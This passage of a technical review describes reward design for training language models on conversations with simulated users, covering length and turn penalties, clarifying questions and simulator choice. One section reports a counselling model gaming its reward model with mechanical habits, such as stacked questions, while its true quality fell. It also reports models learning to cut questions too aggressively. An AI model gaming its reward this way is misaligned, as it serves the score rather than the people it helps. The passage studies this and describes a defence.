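Of these methods, only the one that penalises length just in correct answers makes the penalty strictly conditional on success. It needs a program or a person to check whether each answer is correct, which limits it mostly to maths, code and other tasks with a checkable goal.

GR³ comes close when its quality scores are near 0 for bad answers and near 1 for good ones, because shortening a bad answer then adds little reward. It therefore requires a rough measure of how good an answer is, and the reference answer supplies the scale. With a poor reference, even mediocre answers would soon reach the flat part of the curve, and the model would start shortening its answers too early.

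QGLAS needs less information, only which answers are better than the group's average and by how much. This is its main advantage for open questions, but an above-average answer can still be bad. QGLAS protects good answers in an easy group, but if all 16 answers to a difficult question are wrong, the shorter ones among those the reward model scores above average still earn a bonus. Even so, it rewards short wrong answers more weakly than subtraction does, because the worst answers get no bonus.

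Both methods also depend on the reward model judging quality correctly. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, training for quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on instruction following from 53.0 to 40.1. QGLAS preserved the direction of that training, and the score ended at 39.0. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 29.2 to 26.9 with the same reward model, but rose to 33.1 when a language model graded answers against a list of requirements for each prompt. With those grades, QGLAS cut the length by 28% and the model scored 33.4.

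## Charging for user effort in multi-turn training of language models

Correcting for length can shorten a model's answer, but it can't show whether the model should have asked a question first. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on conversations with a simulated user, usually another language model. Most also penalize the model for the user's effort, measured in turns, tokens or both. They therefore have to decide how much additional success justifies one more turn, as designers of telephone dialogue systems did.

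### Giving a question credit for what follows

Scoring each reply by itself discourages clarifying questions. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating the next part of the conversation before scoring a reply. GPT-4o-mini writes the user's messages, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The program repeats this three times and gives the original reply the average score of the resulting conversations.

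In one example, a user asked for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply gave a function that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, without checking that the user wanted this. Another reply asked about such details first. A helpfulness judge preferred the immediate answer, which looked more complete. A correctness test gave both replies zero, because the first contained the wrong code and the second contained none. When the score included two or three simulated turns, it was much higher for the question than for the immediate answer.

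Simulating conversations throughout training is expensive, so DialogGRPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues published with VagueBench, prepares them in advance. A strong language model proposes several questions for each incomplete request, a simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new situation. The result is a map of possible conversations, in which branches that have uncovered the same information merge. Each conversation has the value

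value = answer coverage − λ × number of turns

Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the final answer omits something the user wanted or assumes something the user didn't want. A question's score is the average value of the conversations that can follow it, plus a small credit for each piece of information it immediately uncovers.

Both parts of the score helped. Removing the value of later conversations from the score lowered coverage on the vaguest requests from 0.67 to 0.60, because the model chose questions that brought immediate gains but led to worse answers. Removing the immediate credit hardly changed coverage on those requests, but the model uncovered less information per question.

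### What another turn costs

CollabLLM charges for tokens and has no separate charge for turns:

reward = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

Success and interactivity each run from 0 to 1, and a language model judges the interactivity. The penalty counts the tokens the user reads and writes. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so 100 tokens lower the reward as much as a drop of five percentage points in success, which equals the penalty for one turn in the restaurant system. For documents, where success means similarity to a reference article, 100 tokens lower the reward as much as a drop of one percentage point.

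At the higher rate, the penalty is 1.5 points for a 15-token question and a 15-token reply combined, and 20 points for a 400-token guess. It therefore discourages long guesses much more than short questions. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens for code and maths and at 10,000 for documents. In the maths tests, the assistant alone wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per conversation before training and 2,370 afterwards, so many conversations probably passed the 2,000-token cap.

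Training still made the conversations both shorter and more successful. The best-known of the four trained versions, which learned from fresh conversations, raised accuracy on maths from 11.0% to 16.5% and the pass rate on code from 9.3% to 13.0%. Its code conversations shrank from 1,590 tokens to 1,310. Wu and colleagues trained some versions without the token penalty, but those also lacked the interactivity score and the simulated turns, so the results don't show how much of the reduction came from the penalty. Better questions could also have shortened conversations by preventing wrong answers.

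DialogGRPO applies a penalty of λ per turn, but Zhang and colleagues don't give λ's value or test training without the penalty. The method compares questions that the model could ask at the same point, so the penalty for the current turn is the same for every useful question and cancels out. The penalty still favours questions that leave fewer to ask later. A question that uncovers nothing scores λ less than the average value of the conversations that could follow.

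Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, charge for turns and tokens together:

effort = 0.5 × turns / limit + 0.1 × user's tokens / limit + 0.4 × assistant's tokens / limit

reward = task success − 0.01 × effort

Each fraction is at most 1, so the penalty for even the greatest possible effort is only one hundredth of the reward for full success. With a limit of four turns in maths and six in code and writing, another turn adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the penalty.

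| | Cost of a turn (points of success) | Cost of 100 assistant tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant system | 5 | 0 |
| CollabLLM, code and maths | 0 | 5, up to the cap |
| CollabLLM, documents | 0 | 1, up to the cap |
| Collaborative Theory of Mind, maths | 0.13 | 0.04, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Collaborative Theory of Mind, code | 0.08 | 0.07, up to 600 tokens |
| Collaborative Theory of Mind, writing | 0.08 | 0.04, up to 900 tokens |

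The restaurant system's turn penalty is 40 to 60 times as large as the one in the newer paper, Collaborative Theory of Mind. By this measure, the newer system should take almost any turn that helps.

### A very small charge can still shorten conversations

In Collaborative Theory of Mind, the model can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft. After writing a draft, it predicts how the user would reply. If it expects an objection, it revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. The model learns to predict better from the simulated user's actual replies. Zeng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way, with and without the penalty for user effort.

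| | Score with charge | Score without | Turns with charge | Turns without | Visible tokens with charge | Visible tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 79.6 | 82.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 541 | 871 |
| Code | 51.1 | 54.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 460 | 527 |
| Writing | 19.1 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 960 | 1,396 |

The scores are the percentage of maths problems solved, the percentage of software tests passed, and the overlap between the document and a reference article. The penalty for user effort worked best on the writing task. Without it, every conversation ran to the six-turn limit, although the extra turn improved the score by only 0.1 points.

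In code, the model trained with the charge lost 3.4 points and saved 0.4 turns. That is about eight points per turn saved, far more than a turn is worth under the formula. The model also scores lower on the reward it was trained on than the model trained without the charge, because the greatest possible saving in effort adds only one point. The losses in code and maths may be chance, since the standard errors are about three points for code and two for maths, and each result comes from one training run. But the fall in visible tokens on maths is much larger than its margin of error.

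Such a small penalty can have a large effect because the training algorithm divides differences in reward by their spread within a group, as Li, Lou and colleagues explained for length penalties. Here a group is four conversations about the same task. If all four solve the problem, their rewards differ only in the effort penalty, so a weight of 0.01 pushes towards shorter conversations as strongly as a weight of 1.

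At a success rate of 80%, all four conversations would succeed in about 41% of groups (0.8⁴), or more if some problems are easier than others. Favouring the shortest conversation is reasonable in those groups. But if all four fail, the algorithm favours the one that took the least user effort. The exchange rate alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a charge will affect training. Varying the weight would have tested this explanation, but Zeng and colleagues did not do so.

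With the charge in place, learning to predict replies also reduced the number of messages users had to write, by 8% in code and 17% in writing, and raised the scores. The hidden drafts take computing time but require no effort from the user.

### Charging only when the answer is right

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, make the reward for efficiency conditional on success, as some length penalties for maths answers do. Their method, Proactive Interactive Reasoning, gives nothing for a wrong answer. A correct one earns

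reward = S × (1 + A × H × (Nmax − n) / (Nmax − 1))

Here S is the basic reward for a correct answer, n is the number of questions, and Nmax is the maximum of five. H is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were, and A indicates whether the second part applies.

The efficiency factor is 1 after one question, 0.75 after two and 0 after five. If the questions are fully helpful, a correct answer earns 2S after one question and 1.75S after two. A second question is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least a seventh, such as from 60% to 69%. Failing quickly earns no more than failing slowly, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to give up.

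Chen and colleagues don't define A. Its label suggests that it is 1 when the model has asked a question and 0 otherwise. If so, a correct direct answer earns S, and a correct answer after one helpful question earns up to 2S. The model would then earn more by asking even when the request was already clear, although Chen and colleagues intended the reward to favour direct answers to such requests. This problem may not show up in their training, because the simulated user opens with a deliberately vague request.

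They also trained the model with parts of the reward missing. On maths problems, the complete reward gave 32.7% accuracy with 1.8 questions per conversation. Removing both helpfulness and efficiency lowered accuracy to 27.5%, with 2.0 questions. With helpfulness alone, the model asked the most questions, 2.6 on average. With efficiency alone, it asked the fewest and accuracy fell to 25.1%.

The training curves show how the last result came about. With only the efficiency reward, the number of questions rose slightly at first, then began to drop around the 40th training step and stayed low. This drop, which Chen and colleagues call "aggressive truncation", reduced accuracy on complex problems. With the complete reward, the model settled at about two questions.

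A penalty that applies only to correct answers can therefore still make a model ask too little. A likely reason is that the model learns to ask less on easy problems, where it needs at most one question and asking less always increases the reward, and then does the same on harder ones. The helpfulness rating counteracts this by rewarding questions that bring useful information.

Asking also helped more on some tasks than on others. Chen and colleagues compared the full system, which had a simulated user, with a version that played the user's part itself and so learned nothing from asking. The simulated user raised accuracy on maths from 20.8% to 32.7% and the pass rate on code from 10.9% to 22.9%. In document editing, it raised the score only from 41.1 to 41.4, yet the model asked exactly one question per conversation. This would make sense if the reward favoured a first question whether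 or not the model needed to ask it.

### Asking when the request is clear

A model that has learned to ask clarifying questions should still answer clear requests directly. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested this with clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. For example, after a story about a trip to the zoo, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child.

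| | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |
| Proactive Interactive Reasoning | 49% | 29% |

CollabLLM, which was trained from the Llama model, asked for clarification far more often than Llama when a question was ambiguous, but also almost three times as often when the question was clear. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, it chose correctly between asking and answering 63% of the time, compared with 53% for Llama. But if only one question in ten were ambiguous, it would be right 70% of the time and Llama 83%. The usefulness of the training therefore depends on how often users ask ambiguous questions.

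CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions did not carry over well to everyday requests. On VagueBench, it asked a question first on only 3% to 4% of vague requests. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with DialogGRPO, it did so on 77% to 82%. Their main model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, asked first on 88% to 91% of vague requests but only 5% of complete ones. This is much better than instructing the same base model to ask when necessary, which led it to ask questions on 43% of complete requests.

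However, DialogGRPO's better answers can't all be due to better questions. Coverage rose about as much on complete requests (0.16), where the model rarely asked anything, as on requests with a vague intent (0.15), so training must also have improved how the model used the information it had. On the vaguest requests, coverage rose by 0.29, so asking probably helped more there.

Zeng and colleagues' model learned to ask questions in only some tasks. Questions made up none of its actions in maths, 3% in code and 33% in writing. When training encouraged a wider mix of actions, these shares rose to 22%, 21% and 46%, but scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points. The maths problems were complete, so there was nothing to clarify. In code, a user could correct a short draft about as easily as answer a question. In writing, the opening request left out most of what the user wanted.

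### Results with real users

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant was instructed to ask questions.

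The comments help explain the second difference. One person complained that the instructed assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also complained about repeating information, so training did not remove the problem. Longer conversations did not automatically annoy people, since ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns but ratings of the other two rose.

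Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study can't show how many turns they would have chosen or how large the penalty per turn should be. The minimum also means the time saved must have come largely from faster exchanges rather than from stopping early.

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller blind comparison on maths problems with missing information. Eight members of the research group made about 500 choices between pairs of models. They preferred the model that had learned to ask questions over the reasoning model it started from in 52% of comparisons and the original in 20%, with the rest tied. Conversations with the trained model took an average of 1.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for the original. The participants knew how to work with language models, and every problem required asking for missing information, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

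### Exploiting a reward model over several turns

Simulating later turns allows a model to get credit for asking questions, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward model's scores. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model on conversations in which another language model played the patient. The counselling model wrote up to four replies, and its reward was the average of the reward model's scores for them. The reward model could see the earlier replies, so it had the information it needed to penalize repeated phrases.

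The model exploited the reward anyway. Its reward scores kept rising, while its results on a separate test of counselling quality rose and then fell, as they had when training covered one reply at a time. The habits it picked up included putting several questions into a single message and offering the patient a choice of options. Either may be fine once, but a counsellor who does the same thing in most replies soon sounds mechanical.

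A penalty per turn could make a model stack more questions in each message, because three questions in one message incur only one penalty. DialogGRPO's immediate credit also rewards a question for uncovering several things at once, although it limits how much credit one question can receive. CollabLLM's token penalty gives the model less reason to stack questions, but its interactivity score rewards relevant questions and could encourage the model to ask too many.

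Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties as bad habits appear. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, and adds to a list at most one undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to score highly. Another model checks all new replies against the list. A reply loses 0.5 points for each listed pattern it contains, except in multi-turn training, where the conversation as a whole loses 0.5 points once for each pattern found in it. A pattern leaves the list when it no longer turns up in the sampled replies.

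With these changing penalties, counselling quality stayed high in multi-turn training. In the single-reply experiment, quality ended at 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 with the reward model alone. Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the bad habits, but a newly trained counselling model exploited the repaired version too, mostly through different habits. A fixed penalty on length or turns would probably miss many such habits, since a stacked question can be short and a conversation full of stacked questions can have few turns.

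### Simulated users who never lose patience

Paek objected in 2006 to training and testing dialogue systems on the same simulated user, since a system may do well by learning that user's quirks. The objection still applies, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the user in both training and simulated tests, and Zeng and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-32B in both.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the user between training and testing in *UserRL*. They built eight training environments, including one where the model plans a trip around the user's preferences and another where it guesses what the user is thinking of. One of their scoring rules discounts progress made on later turns, so it favours quick success without a separate turn penalty. How they scored whole conversations mattered more than how they divided credit among individual turns.

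Models trained with Qwen3-32B as the user also worked well when GPT-4o played the user. This is evidence that they had not learned only one simulator's quirks, although two language models may share unrealistic habits. Training with the stronger simulator was faster and gave better results.

The choice of simulator can also change how many questions the model asks. When Chen and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, accuracy on maths rose from 32.7% to 34.0% and the number of questions rose from 1.8 to 2.3. The reward formula was the same, but the better simulator gave more useful answers, which made asking more worthwhile.

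A simulated user's patience matters just as much. The simulated user in VagueBench will answer questions for ten turns, whereas a real one might leave after three. If each extra turn makes 5% of users give up, a system with an 80% chance of success should ask another question only if the answer would raise that chance above 84.2% for those who stay. The discount factor of 0.95 that Williams and Zweig used gives the same threshold.

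A patient simulator omits this loss, so the designer has to include it in the penalty. If the penalty were only 0.08 points per turn, as in Collaborative Theory of Mind, a question that raised the chance of success from 80% to 80.1% would seem worthwhile. But if real users behaved as in the example, asking it would lower the overall success rate to about 76%.

Simulated users can also make questions look more useful than they are. VagueBench's simulated users give a precise answer whenever a question matches something they know. Real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to explain, so Zhang and colleagues regard their results as a likely upper limit. Wu and colleagues told their simulated users to start with vague or incomplete requests. Someone who begins by saying what they need a laptop for and how much they can spend needs to be asked fewer questions.

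Qian and colleagues found that their models could do even better with real users than with simulated ones, because people naturally offered guidance. A person may volunteer a detail the model didn't ask about, or point out that it is on the wrong track. The value of another question then depends on what the user would have said without it, which a simulator that only answers questions can't show.
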